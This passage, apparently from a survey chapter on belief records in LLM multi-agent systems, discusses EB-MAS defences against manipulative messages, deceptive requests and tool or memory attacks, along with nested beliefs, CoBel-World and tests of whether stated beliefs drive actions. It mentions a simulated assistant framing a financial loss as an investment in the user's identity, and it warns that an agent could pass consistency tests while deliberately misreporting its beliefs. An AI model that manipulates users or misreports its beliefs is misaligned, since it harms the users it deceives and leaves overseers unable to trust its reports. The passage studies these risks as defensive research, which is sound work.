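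For example, the depot agent might write, "Everyone knows the bridge is shut, cancel the van now!" With weights of 0.7 and 0.3, evidence of 0.2 and reliability of 0.5, q is 0.29. If r is 0.8, the mismatch is 0.57. If the agent attaches a signed notice, raising evidence to 0.9 and reliability to 0.8, the mismatch falls to 0.10, although the tone is the same. These invented values illustrate the check's purpose, which is to let a pushy message through when it has good evidence. EB-MAS can accept a change, reduce its size, hold it until someone verifies the evidence, or reject it. It records the evidence and the decision.

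The largest change that EB-MAS allows in a belief gets smaller as the agent's uncertainty about that belief grows. This seems questionable, because in a Bayesian calculation good evidence usually moves an unsure agent more than one that is nearly certain. The limit may help protect an undecided agent from manipulation, but it could also slow learning when the agent needs it most.

EB-MAS also limits how far apparent consensus among agents can influence a belief, using a gate with a value between 0 and 1. The gate closes when the agreeing sources aren't independent, have little evidence, seem to be coordinating, or all belong to one cluster of agents. The prototype traces each message back to its origin, and messages with a common origin don't count as independent support. The depot agent's notice and the clinic agent's forwarded copy would share an origin, but the two nurses' messages would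 not. Tracing origins is a better test of independence than comparing meanings, provided that the messages carry reliable information about where they came from.

Li and colleagues support the design with simulations and a working prototype, which deserve very different weight. The simulations cover an assistant that presents a financial loss as an investment in the user's identity, and a player in the game Werewolf who betrays a partner to win trust. In both, the researchers assumed how beliefs change and how the checks limit them, then ran the process many times. Attacks succeeded less often with the checks. This result illustrates what would happen if the assumptions were right, but it can't show whether a real system would recognize the manipulation, because the simulations used no language model.

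Li and colleagues tested the prototype on a real model, using 1,013 deceptive requests that combined text and images. An automatic judge rated 67.92% of the model's direct responses as unsafe. With EB-MAS, 8.19% of responses were unsafe and got past the defence. EB-MAS wrongly blocked one of 100 harmless cases, but one error in 100 is compatible with a true rate of several per cent. When they expanded the harmless set to 1,013 cases, it blocked 25 (2.47%). With a language model checking alone, only 3.65% of responses were unsafe and got through, but it blocked about a quarter of the harmless cases.

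When the threshold was set to limit false blocking to 5%, the share of unsafe responses fell to 6.71%. With a limit of 1%, the system blocked nothing, and the unsafe share returned to 67.92%. A second automatic judge agreed with the first in about 82% of the cases compared, so the exact percentages depend somewhat on the judge.

These requests tested whether the system could block bad responses from one model, which is a different task from revising beliefs in a dialogue. In a test of attacks through tools and stored memories, EB-MAS reduced the selection of malicious tools from 6.50% of 400 cases to none. But a plain list of trusted tools did equally well, so this result doesn't show that a belief graph adds anything.

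A later four-round test is more relevant to repeated reports. Some attacks repeated a claim from one source or presented related sources as separate, and others used a trusted source to shift a belief gradually. An agent based on GPT-4o-mini accepted 74 of 240 unsafe updates. A list of verified sources cut this to 24, and full EB-MAS cut it to zero without blocking any of the 219 legitimate updates that the agent had approved. When Li and colleagues switched off the checks for shared origins and for accumulated small changes at once, the number returned to 74. The test therefore can't show how much of the protection came from recognizing a repeated source.

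In the delivery example, the depot agent could attach an identifier to its road notice, and the clinic agent could keep that identifier when forwarding the notice. The transport agent would then list two senders but count the notice as one piece of evidence. A careless or dishonest agent could still remove the identifier or invent a new one. Li and colleagues leave forged origins to future tests.

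## Recording what agents believe about one another

At half past ten the van has reached the barrier, and the transport agent has told the depot agent that the north bridge is closed. The depot agent must now decide whether to tell the clinic agent. If the clinic agent hasn't heard, it may send its own courier over the same bridge to meet the van. If it has heard, another message is a waste. The depot agent believes that the bridge is closed in both cases, so that entry alone doesn't help it decide. It needs a nested belief, which is a belief about another agent's belief:

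`bel(depot, bel(clinic, open(north_bridge)))`

A nested entry, which records what one agent believes about another's beliefs, also helps an inspector explain why an agent sent no message. If the depot agent never warned the clinic, the transcript contains no message to examine, but the nested entry would show whether the depot agent believed the clinic agent already knew, or believed it was mistaken and still sent nothing.

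Nested beliefs affect what an agent should say as well as whether it should speak. Shvo, Klassen and McIlraith (2020), in *Towards the Role of Theory of Mind in Explanation*, give the example of a shared house where the floor is wet because rain came through a hole in the roof. Bob knows about the hole but slept through the rain. Tom noticed the rain but has been away and doesn't know about the hole. Mary knows both facts, so she tells Bob that it rained and tells Tom about the hole. In their definition, a statement explains the wet floor to Bob if, after revising his beliefs to include it, he believes that the floor is wet and his beliefs are still consistent. Mary relies on her own beliefs about what Bob believes and how he revises his beliefs, so her explanation may fail if she is wrong about either.

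The clinic agent has the nurse's report from eight o'clock, so just being told that the bridge is closed may not convince it. A depot agent with a record of what the clinic agent believes could add that the bridge closed after eight.

### Common knowledge and common ground

Sometimes one level of nesting isn't enough. Suppose the transport agent proposes to hand over the box at a petrol station on the southern road. It will send the van only if it expects the clinic agent to send someone, and the clinic agent will send someone only if it expects the van. The clinic agent acknowledges the proposal, but it doesn't know whether its acknowledgement arrived, so it can't be sure the van will come. If the transport agent acknowledges the acknowledgement, it will have the same doubt about its last message. Each message that arrives adds a level of nested belief, but the next level is always missing.

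A fact is common knowledge in a group if everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. The mutual belief that joint intentions require has the same structure, with belief in place of knowledge. Logicians write `E(p)` for "everyone in the group believes p" and `C(p)` for the whole series:

`C(p) = E(p) ∧ E(E(p)) ∧ E(E(E(p))) ∧ ...`

*Comprehensive Multi-Agent Epistemic Planning* (2021) includes both operators in its language for agents that plan around one another's beliefs, so a program can write the endless series as one formula. But a symbol for common knowledge doesn't give the agents a way to reach it over an unreliable network.

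Common ground is what each participant takes to be shared and thinks the others also take to be shared. Participants can be wrong about this. After one acknowledgement, a clinic agent and a transport agent can treat a petrol station as the agreed place and act on it, although a lost message might later show that they had different places in mind. Designers should therefore store the messages behind each record of common ground, so that an inspector can see whether the clinic agent agreed to the place or the transport agent only assumed it had.

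### Why practical systems stop after one or two levels

The number of possible entries grows quickly with each level. Suppose five agents track 20 propositions, such as whether each of 20 roads is open. The count below leaves out an agent's beliefs about its own beliefs.

| Level | Example | Possible entries |
|---|---|---|
| Plain belief | The depot agent believes p | 5 × 20 = 100 |
| Belief about another's belief | The depot agent believes that the clinic agent believes p | 5 × 4 × 20 = 400 |
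| One level deeper | The depot agent believes that the clinic agent believes that the depot agent believes p | 5 × 4 × 4 × 20 = 1,600 |

The next level would have 6,400 entries. With three levels, a single message about one road could affect 105 entries, and the agents would have little direct evidence for most of them. The depot agent can read the clinic agent's messages, but it usually has to guess what the clinic agent thinks the depot agent believes.

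Planning programs run into the same growth. *E-PDDL* (2021), a format for describing planning problems that involve beliefs, has a field for the maximum depth of nesting. Some planners need this limit because they turn nested beliefs into ordinary facts before they start, and the list of facts could otherwise be infinite. Other planners don't use the field. They use a network of possible situations, with links showing which ones each agent considers possible. A finite network can represent endless nesting, though the clinic's manager would find it much harder to read than a list of entries. *Depth-bounded Epistemic Logic* (2023) limits each agent's depth of reasoning in the logic itself, and notes that this often makes it much easier to determine whether a formula can be true.

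*Adaptive Theory of Mind for LLM-based Multi-Agent Coordination* (Mu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) cites studies suggesting that people typically reason about one another only up to the second level, and it applies the same limit to its agents.

### Replacing the deeper levels with one entry

A proposal from 1995 avoids the deeper levels when the partners cooperate. Taylor, in *Generating efficient belief models for task-oriented dialogues* (the circulating copy bears the date 2018), argues that deeply nested beliefs are useful only for equally deep reasoning, which in practice means attempting or detecting deception. If nobody needs to mislead anybody, an agent's deeper beliefs about a fact will normally match its shallower ones, so it doesn't need to store each level. For each fact, an agent keeps only three entries:

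- its own belief
- its belief about its partner's belief
- a "residual mutual belief", which covers all the deeper levels together.

If both agents have all three entries, they mutually believe the fact. If an agent gets evidence that the deeper levels differ from one another, the third entry becomes undefined.

Taylor illustrates this with the Map Task, in which Doris has to guide Fred along a route that only her map shows. Their maps share some landmarks, and each expects the other's map to show every landmark on their own until the conversation shows otherwise. Doris says that the first part of the route goes left of the palm beach, but Fred's map has no palm beach. Fred's record for "we can place the first part of the route" then changes as follows.

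| Moment | Fred's own belief | His belief about Doris's belief | Residual mutual belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doris describes the route | No | Yes | Yes, by assumption |
| Fred says that he doesn't understand | No | Yes | No |
| Doris places the beach relative to a swamp on Fred's map | Yes | Yes | Yes |

After Fred's remark, a truth maintenance system removes the assumption that Doris thinks he is following. A similar system stores the justifications for the transport agent's beliefs. Taylor adds a time marker to entries about what a partner doesn't believe, because these entries go out of date as the partner learns more. The program gives priority to the most recent evidence.

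Taylor had built a fast, working model for the Map Task by hand, but the program meant to generate such models automatically was still unfinished. The proposal also covers only two agents. If a designer extended it to five, with one residual entry per fact for the whole group, each agent would need 20 + 80 + 20 = 120 entries, however deep the reasoning went.

The scheme allows private goals as long as they don't require an agent to mislead its partner. The transport agent could therefore keep its cap private. But if it told the depot agent that the bridge was open while believing it was closed, it would have to track a difference between what it believes and what it wants the depot agent to think it believes, and the three entries have no place to record that difference.

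### How CoBel-World decides when to speak

CoBel-World is a system in which LLM agents use nested beliefs to decide whether to send a message. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Collaborative Belief Reasoning with LLMs for Efficient Multi-Agent Collaboration*, revised in 2026, write each belief as a short structured statement:

`Alice BELIEVE Bob HOLD banana`

`Alice BELIEVE Bob BELIEVE apple IN bedroom`

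They call the first kind zero-order and the second first-order, and use no higher orders. *E-PDDL* counts the same two statements as depth one and depth two, so a reader comparing systems has to check where the numbering starts. The agents are searching a simulated house for objects.

1. Agree on templates. Before the task, Alice proposes the kinds of belief that the task needs, such as `?agent BELIEVE ?object IN ?room`. Bob comments on the list, and Alice revises it until he is satisfied.
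2. Update her own beliefs. Alice's language model adds what she sees and what Bob tells her.
3. Update her beliefs about Bob's beliefs. Using only the messages, the model takes Bob's point of view and lists what he could have learned from them. This helps to keep Alice's private information out of her picture of what Bob knows.
4. Predict her own next steps. The model reasons about where the remaining objects might be and writes a plan.
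5. Predict Bob's next steps. The model writes as if it were Bob and lists the three best plans he might follow.
6. Decide whether to speak. The model compares the two agents' plans and information. If it finds a serious conflict, Alice sends Bob the facts he lacks and her plan. If not, she carries on without a message.

Wang and colleagues model the update and prediction steps on Bayesian filtering, a method for tracking a changing situation with probabilities. However, the language model writes out statements and plans rather than calculating probabilities.

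The prompt for the last step lists two kinds of conflict, incompatible plans (such as both agents planning to search the same living room) and important differences in what the agents know, and includes an instruction to tolerate minor differences. Under this rule, the depot agent would warn the clinic agent about the bridge if it expected the clinic to send a courier across, but would stay silent if the clinic agent was only waiting for the box.

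Wang and colleagues tested pairs of agents on two benchmarks. In TDW-MAT, the agents carry objects to a bed within 3,000 frames of simulated time, and the score is the share they deliver. In C-WAH, they do household jobs such as setting a table, and the score is the number of steps they take. C-WAH has one version in which agents receive full information about the objects in their room and another in which they rely on simulated vision. The models were Qwen3-32B, DeepSeek-V3.2 and GPT-4o, with three trials each. The rival LLM systems were CoELA, which writes messages at fixed points, and CaPo, which holds discussions over several rounds when certain events occur. The results with GPT-4o were:

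| Test | Best rival result | CoBel-World result | CoELA message tokens | CoBel-World message tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TDW-MAT, share delivered | 80.7% | 85.1% | 2,512 | 901 |
| C-WAH with full room information, steps | 59.9 | 52.3 | 993 | 314 |
| C-WAH with simulated vision, steps | 98.7 | 71.3 | 931 | 290 |

Across the models, Wang and colleagues report that CoBel-World had 64 to 79% less communication and 4 to 28% better task efficiency than the strongest baseline. The 4% is a difference in percentage points on TDW-MAT. Their averages for each model and setting imply slightly wider ranges. CoBel-World used 61 to 84% fewer message tokens (the pieces of text, often parts of words, that a language model reads and writes) than CoELA, and took 2 to 28% fewer steps in C-WAH than the best rival. The smallest reduction in steps came with Qwen3-32B and simulated vision, where CoBel-World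 took 99.3 steps and a pair of conventional planners without a language model took 101.6.

### What the communication figure counts

The communication figure counts only the tokens that agents generate for communication. It excludes the text that the language model reads and writes to update both levels of belief, predict both agents' plans and judge whether the plans conflict. CoBel-World has a separate prompt for each of these five jobs, and Wang and colleagues don't report the total number of tokens used. CoBel-World's agents send each other less text, but the system could still use more tokens overall than one whose agents communicate more and keep no beliefs.

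Wang and colleagues also tested the system with parts removed, using GPT-4o on C-WAH with full room information. Without the structured notation, the agents took 55 steps instead of 52. Without the belief updates and predictions, they took 68, which is worse than either rival LLM system. Most of the benefit in this test therefore came from the reasoning about beliefs and plans. But the researchers removed the reasoning about an agent's own situation and the reasoning about its partner together, so the result doesn't show how much the nested beliefs contributed.

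Larger teams finished sooner, in 47 steps with three agents and 43 with four. Extra agents can carry more objects, so some improvement would be likely even without better coordination. The number of partner beliefs for each proposition rises from two in a pair to twelve in a team of four, and Wang and colleagues don't report how many tokens the larger teams used. In TDW-MAT, two CoELA agents delivered 63% of the objects, a mixed pair delivered 73%, and two CoBel-World agents delivered 80%. An agent can apparently benefit from recording its partner's beliefs even if the partner keeps no such record.

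Nested entries can be wrong in the same ways as plain ones. Once, after Alice told Bob that she would continue exploring the office and carry objects to the bed, the system wrongly recorded that Bob believed that Alice believed the bed was in the office. An inspector could trace this mistake to the message. In another case, Alice's model correctly placed Bob in the office but still sent her there, duplicating his work.

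### Mixed results from another team of agents

*Evaluating Theory of Mind and Internal Beliefs in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Kostka and Chudziak, 2026) reports no such consistent improvement. Three agents supply a simulated city, one with food, one with medicine and one with security. Districts use supplies every turn and lose health when stocks run low. The score is the districts' average final health after up to seven turns per agent.

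Kostka and Chudziak compared four conditions.

| | No section for the agent's own beliefs | Own beliefs, with a logic check |
|---|---|---|
| No section on other agents | Base case | Own beliefs only |
| Predictions of other agents' plans and actions | Beliefs about others only | Both |

For the logic check, the system translates an agent's written beliefs into rules, and a program called Clingo tests whether the rules are consistent. If they aren't, the system finds a small set of statements that produces the contradiction and explains the problem to the agent, which has up to three attempts to correct it. The check can catch an agent that places itself in two districts at once, but not a belief that is consistent and false, such as a mistaken expectation that another agent will deliver medicine next turn.

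The five models were GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Llama 3.1 8B and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, all since replaced by newer models. GPT-4o scored highly in every condition, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did about as well. The weaker models varied more. GPT-3.5 Turbo improved with both additions, while Llama 3.1 8B did best when it wrote down only its beliefs about others and got worse when it also had to write down its own. Less capable models often mispredicted what the others would do, so they coordinated poorly.

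Kostka and Chudziak suggest that the extra reasoning can overload a weak model. That is plausible, but they don't report the number of trials or test the differences for statistical significance, so some of the variation may be due to chance.

### An earlier test with three agents

In *Theory of Mind for Multi-Agent Collaboration via Large Language Models*, Li, Chong and colleagues (2023), a different team from the designers of EB-MAS, had found a large benefit from a simpler record. Three agents had to find and defuse five bombs in five rooms. Each agent had only some of the coloured wire cutters, and each bomb needed one to three cuts in the right order. In one condition, the agents kept this record, a written description of the rooms and bombs, and updated it with new observations.

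| GPT-4 agents | Without a written belief state | With one |
|---|---|---|
| Rounds to finish | 28.3 | 12.3 |
| Valid actions | 71.8% | 86.1% |
| Correct about what they themselves knew | 80.0% | 97.2% |
| Correct about what a teammate knew | 60.0% | 80.1% |
| Correct about what a teammate thought they knew | 64.3% | 69.4% |

These figures come from three trials. The written description contained only an agent's own beliefs about the world, yet the agents also became better at working out what their teammates knew. One likely reason is that they remembered more of what had happened. Without the description, each agent kept only the rules and the previous two rounds, because the models could take in little text. Current models can take in far more, so it might help them less.

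The agents still had trouble when one of them had broadcast a false intention. In one case, Alpha announced a move to Room 8, which it couldn't reach. When the researchers asked the model whether Charlie knew that Alpha knew what was in the room, its answer didn't account for Alpha never having got there. Li and colleagues suggest adding teammates' beliefs to the written record, and CoBel-World later did something close to this.

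### What could explain the different results

A more capable model is less likely to make false predictions about its partners, but ability can't fully explain the results. GPT-4o did better with CoBel-World than with the rival systems, but in the city simulation it did well with or without the extra beliefs, so it may have had little room to improve there.

The tasks also differed in how much agents had to infer about one another. In the city task, each agent's role already determined which resource it would bring. In CoBel-World's household tasks, either agent could search any room or pick up any object, so knowing the other's plan could prevent wasted work. The bomb task added a severe memory limit, and even a record of an agent's own beliefs could help with that.

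Deeper reasoning about a partner can cause a failure. Suppose the depot agent and the transport agent both know that the clinic agent hasn't heard about the bridge. If each predicts that the other will send the warning, neither sends it. Mu and colleagues tested this problem in a repeated game in which two agents scored only if they chose different options and couldn't communicate. A level-zero agent ignored its partner's reasoning, a level-one agent assumed its partner was at level zero, and a level-two agent assumed its partner was at level one.

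When each agent could see only its partner's previous choice, two level-one agents scored nothing in 15 rounds because, after each failure, each expected the other to switch and so did not switch itself. Two level-two agents also scored nothing, but pairs one level apart scored the maximum of 75 points. Mu and colleagues then built an agent that estimates its partner's level from how well each level has predicted the partner's past choices. It averaged at least 70 points with every fixed partner. The levels mattered less in a version with three options and more random models, where mismatched pairs often succeeded. An extra level of belief can therefore make an agent worse with one partner and better with another, even if its reasoning is correct.

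Agents that can talk have a simpler remedy, because either one can announce its plan. The most important difference between CoBel-World and Kostka and Chudziak's city simulation may be when their agents send messages. CoBel-World uses its record to detect a likely clash and send a message about it. Agents in the city simulation share a message every turn whatever their beliefs contain, so better beliefs about others can improve what they say and do but can't reduce the number of messages.

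No one has yet isolated this effect in these systems. A suitable experiment would give the same model and task to agents with and without beliefs about their partners. In each case, half the agents would send a message every turn and half would decide when to speak. The experiment would also need to count the tokens the agents use for their beliefs as well as those in their messages.

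## Testing whether the record governs what the agent does

Suppose the transport agent's record contains `open(north_bridge)` and the van goes north. The entry fits the action, but the agent may have ignored it and taken the northern road because it was cheaper, or written the entry afterwards to explain its choice. A developer can check a Jason agent's code. If the plan for the northern road lists `open(north_bridge)` among its conditions, the agent can't start that plan without the entry. A language model has no such fixed link between a sentence in its prompt and the action it chooses.

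A stored statement counts as a belief only if the agent uses it to choose what to do, and Li and colleagues define belief similarly for EB-MAS. A designer needs to run an experiment to find out whether an LLM agent uses a stored statement in this way.

### Three kinds of record

| Kind of record | How the transport agent's designer gets it | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| External record | Ordinary code works out "north bridge open" from the messages and puts it in the prompt | It may affect how the agent talks about the bridge but not which road it takes |
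| Self-report | The language model writes down its beliefs when asked | The model may choose a road first and then write a belief to fit |
| Activation reading | A separate program estimates the belief from the model's activations | The activations may contain the information although the model doesn't use it in choosing |

The Belief Engine keeps an external record, and the stances its agents express closely match the ones they were assigned. That match is evidence only about what agents say, since an agent could argue firmly that the bridge is open and still book travel on the southern road, which avoids the bridge. Activation readings usually come from a probe, a simple statistical model that researchers train to predict a fact from the activations.

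### Changing an entry

The most direct test is to edit the record and see whether the action changes.

1. Save everything the agent has at the moment of decision, including the transcript.
2. Change one entry so that a different action becomes the right one, and write down that action before running the agent. Changing `open(north_bridge)` to `~open(north_bridge)` should keep the van off the northern road. To test a goal, change the deadline from noon today to noon tomorrow, which should stop the agent booking a van this morning.
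3. Run the agent from the saved state, several times if its output varies.
4. In the same situations, change an entry that has no bearing on the choice, such as the colour of the van, and count how often the action changes in the same way.
5. Subtract the rate for irrelevant edits from the rate for relevant ones.

In an invented example, a tester makes 100 relevant edits to the record, and the agent's action changes as predicted in 62 of them. Irrelevant edits in the same 100 situations produce the same change in 10, because the model's output varies and any change to a prompt can disturb it. The tester can attribute the difference of 52 percentage points to the record. If the runs are independent, the 95% confidence interval is roughly 41 to 63 points.

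The 52% doesn't measure how often the record determines the agent's actions in normal use, because the tester chose edits that ought to matter. The total can also hide a failure in one type of entry. If half the edits were to beliefs and half to goals, the 62 successes might include 48 belief edits and only 14 goal edits, and the goal entries would then have little influence.

In the 38 failures, the transcript may still have contained the clinic agent's message that the bridge was open, and the agent being tested may have relied on that message instead of the edited entry. The tester can repeat those cases with both the entry and the message changed. If the van then stays off the bridge, the agent was acting on the transcript.

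Bilgin, Sami and colleagues (2025), in *The Effect of Belief Boxes and Open-mindedness on Persuasion*, edited the beliefs of debating agents. Each agent's prompt could contain a "belief box", a list of statements with strengths from 1 (very low) to 5 (very high). The agents debated 46 cases in professional ethics, such as whether someone who sells an insurance policy has acted in bad faith. One agent tried to talk another out of a belief of strength 5. The researchers varied whether the persuader's box contained the view it was arguing for, the opposite view, or nothing. The other agent rated its own belief repeatedly over four rounds.

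With all three models (Llama 3.3, Phi-4 and GPT-4o-mini), persuaders did better when the view they were arguing for was in their box at strength 5 than at strength 1. When the box contained the opposite view, greater strength made them slightly more persuasive with Phi-4 but less persuasive with the other two models. So the box affected how well the agents argued, but the experiment can't show whether it would affect a choice of road, because the agents only talked and the measure of success was another agent's rating of itself.

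The same text can also affect different models very differently. In another of the experiments, an agent started with the correct answer to a multiple-choice question and debated one or three agents that shared a wrong answer. Every agent was told to be very open-minded. Llama 3.3 gave up the correct answer in 18.4% of debates against one opponent and 15.0% against three, while GPT-4o-mini did so in 3.2% and 0.6%. Designers who replace an agent's model should therefore repeat the edit test.

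Some evidence about actions comes from ultimatum games, in which one player proposes how to split a sum of money and the other accepts or rejects the offer. In *Effects of Theory of Mind and Prosocial Beliefs on Steering Human-Aligned Behaviors* (2025), agents were assigned fair, greedy or selfless beliefs, which controlled the type of offer more than its size. The agents rarely chose strategies that contradicted their beliefs, but greedy proposers settled at 60 to 64% of the pot on average, below the paper's comparison norm of at least 70%.

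### Predicting the action from the record

If the record governs the agent's choices, an outsider should be able to use it to predict them.

1. Take entries that the agent or its software wrote before the action.
2. Show them to a person or a program, with the list of available actions but without the transcript.
3. Collect predictions for decisions that played no part in setting up the prediction method.
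4. Compare the accuracy with that of a guesser who ignores the record. If the transport agent goes north on 90% of days, guessing "north" every time is right 90% of the time.

Smolin and Wilder's *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) tested whether a single degree of belief could predict many of a model's answers. It used 500 cases in each of three domains: whether to test a patient for chronic kidney disease, whether a player in a game of Werewolf was the werewolf, and which of two conditions in a social science experiment would produce the higher average. For each case, a model answered 16 separate questions, three about how likely something was and 13 requiring a decision.

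The researchers assumed that each case had one hidden degree of belief, z, between 0 and 1, and that the probability of choosing an action depended on it as follows:

`logit Pr(action) = α + β logit(z)`

Here `logit(z) = ln(z/(1 - z))`, and the researchers estimated α and a positive β for each question. The model is equally likely to act or not when `logit(z) = -α/β`. For example, if α were -0.8 and β were 2 for sending the van north, that point would be a belief of about 0.6 that the bridge is open.

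For new cases, they then estimated z from some of the answers and used it to predict the others. For the most capable models, the predictions put pairs of cases in the right order about 80 to 95% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Less capable models were much less predictable. Adding a second hidden number brought no detectable improvement.

For the best models, the probability stated in answer to one direct question provided over 90% of the predictive performance above chance that Smolin and Wilder got from all the other answers. This result is useful to an inspector who can only ask the transport agent how likely it is that the bridge is open.

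Knowing the probability a model assigns isn't always enough to predict what it will do, though. The researchers worded equivalent decisions in three ways: act if the probability exceeds one third, act on the basis that a miss is twice as bad as a false alarm, or take a bet that pays two to one. Weaker models often needed more confidence to take the bet. GPT-5.6 Terra, the strongest of the three models compared in detail, came closest to the instructed thresholds. All these tests used single decisions outside any dialogue. They show that a model's answers are consistent with each other, but not that a stored entry caused them.

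Self-reports did much worse in an earlier study of role-play. Mannekote, Davies and colleagues (2025), in *Do Role-Playing Agents Practice What They Preach?*, asked three open-weight models how people's characteristics would affect their behaviour in a game, then had the models play it as those people. A player with $10 decides how much to send to a partner, who receives three times the amount sent and decides how much to return.

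Llama 3.1 70B first ranked age groups by how trusting it expected them to be. When it played people of those ages, the amounts it sent followed exactly the reverse order. When the researchers instead asked how many dollars each group would send, the ranking matched the amounts perfectly. But with the dollar question, the three models' estimates of the share of variation in payments that would come from differences in openness, a personality trait, were wrong by more than 50 percentage points. Anyone who asks an agent for its beliefs should therefore try more than one wording and check each answer against what the agent does.

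Mannekote and colleagues also put beliefs into the prompts. Giving a model its own stated beliefs improved consistency in some cases, but imposing different beliefs tended to reduce consistency. An edited entry may therefore influence the model less than one it would have written itself, which could explain some failures in an edit test.

### Looking for actions the record can't explain

Suppose that on 20 mornings the transport agent records a probability of 0.7 that the bridge is open. It goes north on 14 mornings and south on the other six, and the bridge was open on exactly those 14 mornings. The probability was well calibrated, but the agent must have used information missing from the record, perhaps a traffic bulletin that it read but didn't store.

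A tester can look for such omissions in three steps.

1. Group decisions for which the record has the same relevant entries.
2. Within each group, check whether the agent's choice helps to predict what turned out to be true.
3. If it does, search the transcript and the results from the agent's tools for information that the record left out.

Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, express the condition as `a ⊥ θ | p`, meaning that once an observer knows the stated probability p, the action a gives no further information about the true state θ. They tested it on four diagnostic tasks on heart disease, diabetes, and fever and crying in children. A model gave the probability of a medical condition in one conversation and, in a separate one, diagnosed it, ruled it out or declined to decide.

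All 16 combinations of model and task failed the test, so the models' actions contained information that their stated probabilities didn't. Knowing the action reduced the error in predicting the true diagnosis by an average of 15% for Llama 4 Scout, but only 5 to 6% for DeepSeek-R1 and for GPT-5 at two levels of reasoning. The confidence intervals for DeepSeek-R1 and for GPT-5 at the lower reasoning level included zero.

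An agent that reported random probabilities and acted at random would pass this test, so Yamin and colleagues added a second one. As the stated probability of a condition rises, the agent's choices should shift towards actions that are better when the condition is present. Choices clearly shifted this way in nine of the 16 combinations, six results were inconclusive, and Llama 4 Scout failed on fever. In the cases tested, an agent that passes both tests is indistinguishable from a roughly rational one that believes what it reports. The researchers warn that a sufficiently sophisticated agent could still pass while deliberately misreporting its beliefs.

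A preference can also look like a hidden belief in the omission test. Suppose the transport agent avoids the north bridge on icy mornings to protect the van, and the council also tends to close the bridge in ice. The agent's choice would then help predict closures even if the agent had no unrecorded belief about them. Yamin and colleagues acknowledge that behaviour doesn't show which explanation is right, and they choose to count such information as part of the belief.

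A record of goals needs the same scrutiny. *Diagnosing and Improving Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) describes another study by Yamin and colleagues, which found that language models tended to revert to their own preferences instead of adopting those a user specified. The transport agent might therefore keep choosing the cheaper road even though its record lists punctuality as its main goal.

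### What written reasoning reveals and omits

Many LLM agents write out their reasoning before they act. This text is a self-report, but the model also reads it while producing the rest of its answer, so it can affect the action as well as describe it. Whether it does so in practice is disputed. *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* (Das and Dube, 2026) summarizes earlier work by Lanham and colleagues (2023) and Chen and colleagues (2025) as finding that reasoning models settle on their decisions early in the text and that the rest has little effect on the answer. Such text would mostly justify a decision already made.

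Smolin and Wilder had two models reason about the same case five times, then asked them repeatedly for a probability with each piece of reasoning in context. Typically, about half the variation in the answers for a case came from which piece of reasoning the model had. To learn what the transport agent believed at nine o'clock, an inspector should therefore question a copy that has the agent's full transcript and reasoning, because a fresh copy of the same model may give a different answer.

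Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube tracked a model's beliefs and decisions sentence by sentence through its reasoning. The 14-billion-parameter model played 250 games of the repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which two players choose in each round whether to cooperate or defect. Each player does better in a single round by defecting, but both do better if they both cooperate than if they both defect. The model's opponents followed fixed strategies that it had to work out. After each sentence, the researchers cut off the reasoning, asked which strategy the opponent was using and what the model would do, and measured the probability the model assigned to each possible answer.

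The model's belief about its opponent usually settled well before its decision. Against an opponent that always cooperated, the belief settled at a median of 40% of the way through the text, and the decision at 98%. For every opponent, changes in belief predicted later changes in decision better than the reverse. One would expect this order if the belief guided the decision, although timing alone doesn't prove that it did. The researchers also removed sentences one at a time and found that some removals strongly changed the model's predictions for later sentences.

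Reasoning that affects the decision isn't always correct. One opponent, tit for tat, copied the model's previous move, so the best response was to cooperate. The model's average probability of choosing the best action against this opponent was 0.71 before any reasoning and 0.35 after the full text. In 95% of the rounds where the model ended with the wrong belief about this opponent, it had held the right one earlier in the text. An inspector who read only the last few lines would miss where the belief changed.

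The researchers also looked for ideas missing from the written reasoning. They used the Jacobian lens, which estimates from a model's activations which words it is disposed to produce. In 71% of rounds, words about punishment and retaliation appeared in these estimates but nowhere in the written reasoning. For words about exploitation, the figure was 74%. In one game, "exploit" appeared in the estimates 605 tokens before the model wrote it.

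Das and Dube conclude that written reasoning gives a partial account of how the model decides. The unwritten words are suggestive, but they counted a word if it was among the top 20 candidates at any point, and a long text gives a word many chances to qualify. They also didn't test whether suppressing these ideas in the activations changes the decisions, which they suggest for future work. They studied one model of moderate size and leave open whether much larger models behave the same way.

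### Reading beliefs from activations

By 2023, researchers had trained probes that could separate true statements from false ones using a model's activations. Researchers have since tested whether a model acts on what such a probe finds. In *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026) studied three open-weight models in repeated two-player games, a form of poker, and The Chameleon, in which players try to identify the one who doesn't know a secret word. They trained probes to predict hidden facts, such as an opponent's card, from the activations just before the model chose its action. They also asked the models directly about the same facts.

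The probes were more accurate than the models' answers on four of the five kinds of fact. To check that the probes weren't doing the inference themselves, the researchers trained equally simple predictors on the game information in the prompt. These predictors were nearly as accurate as the probes at identifying an opponent's strategy, which takes little more than counting past moves, but they stayed near chance on facts that needed more calculation. The models had apparently computed some facts that did not appear in their answers.

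They also made poor use of this information. In about 95% of the repeated games, the model would have earned more by playing the best reply to the belief decoded by the probe. Llama 3.1 70B covered only 34% of the distance between random play and the best possible play.

Sobotka and colleagues also ran an edit test on the activations. They shifted the activations along the probe's direction for a different belief, then checked whether the model's choices moved closer to those it made when that belief was true. In the repeated games this happened in around 70% of trials, compared with 50% by chance. In poker, one of the models stayed at about chance. The beliefs decoded with the probes therefore had a weak influence on actions.

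Writing the same beliefs into the prompt changed the models' choices much more, although it didn't consistently improve their results. An external record in the prompt seems better than a probe if a designer wants entries that an agent will respond to. A probe is more useful for finding information that the agent has but doesn't mention.

A probe of this kind can also miss an agent's mistaken belief. Sobotka and colleagues trained theirs to predict the truth, and they define a belief as the most accurate information that a simple probe can recover. Suppose the transport agent has read both the nurse's report and the closure notice, and wrongly concludes that the bridge is open. A probe trained on the actual state of bridges might pick up the evidence in the notice and output "closed". The clinic's manager would then have a good estimate of the state of the bridge, but would not know what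 belief led the agent to send the van north.

The readings can also get worse during a long exchange. Sobotka and colleagues compared changes in the decoded beliefs with the changes that Bayes' rule required. In the repeated games, the correlation between the two fell to less than half its initial value by the tenth round. A designer who tests a probe only on a dialogue's opening messages may therefore overestimate how well it will work later.

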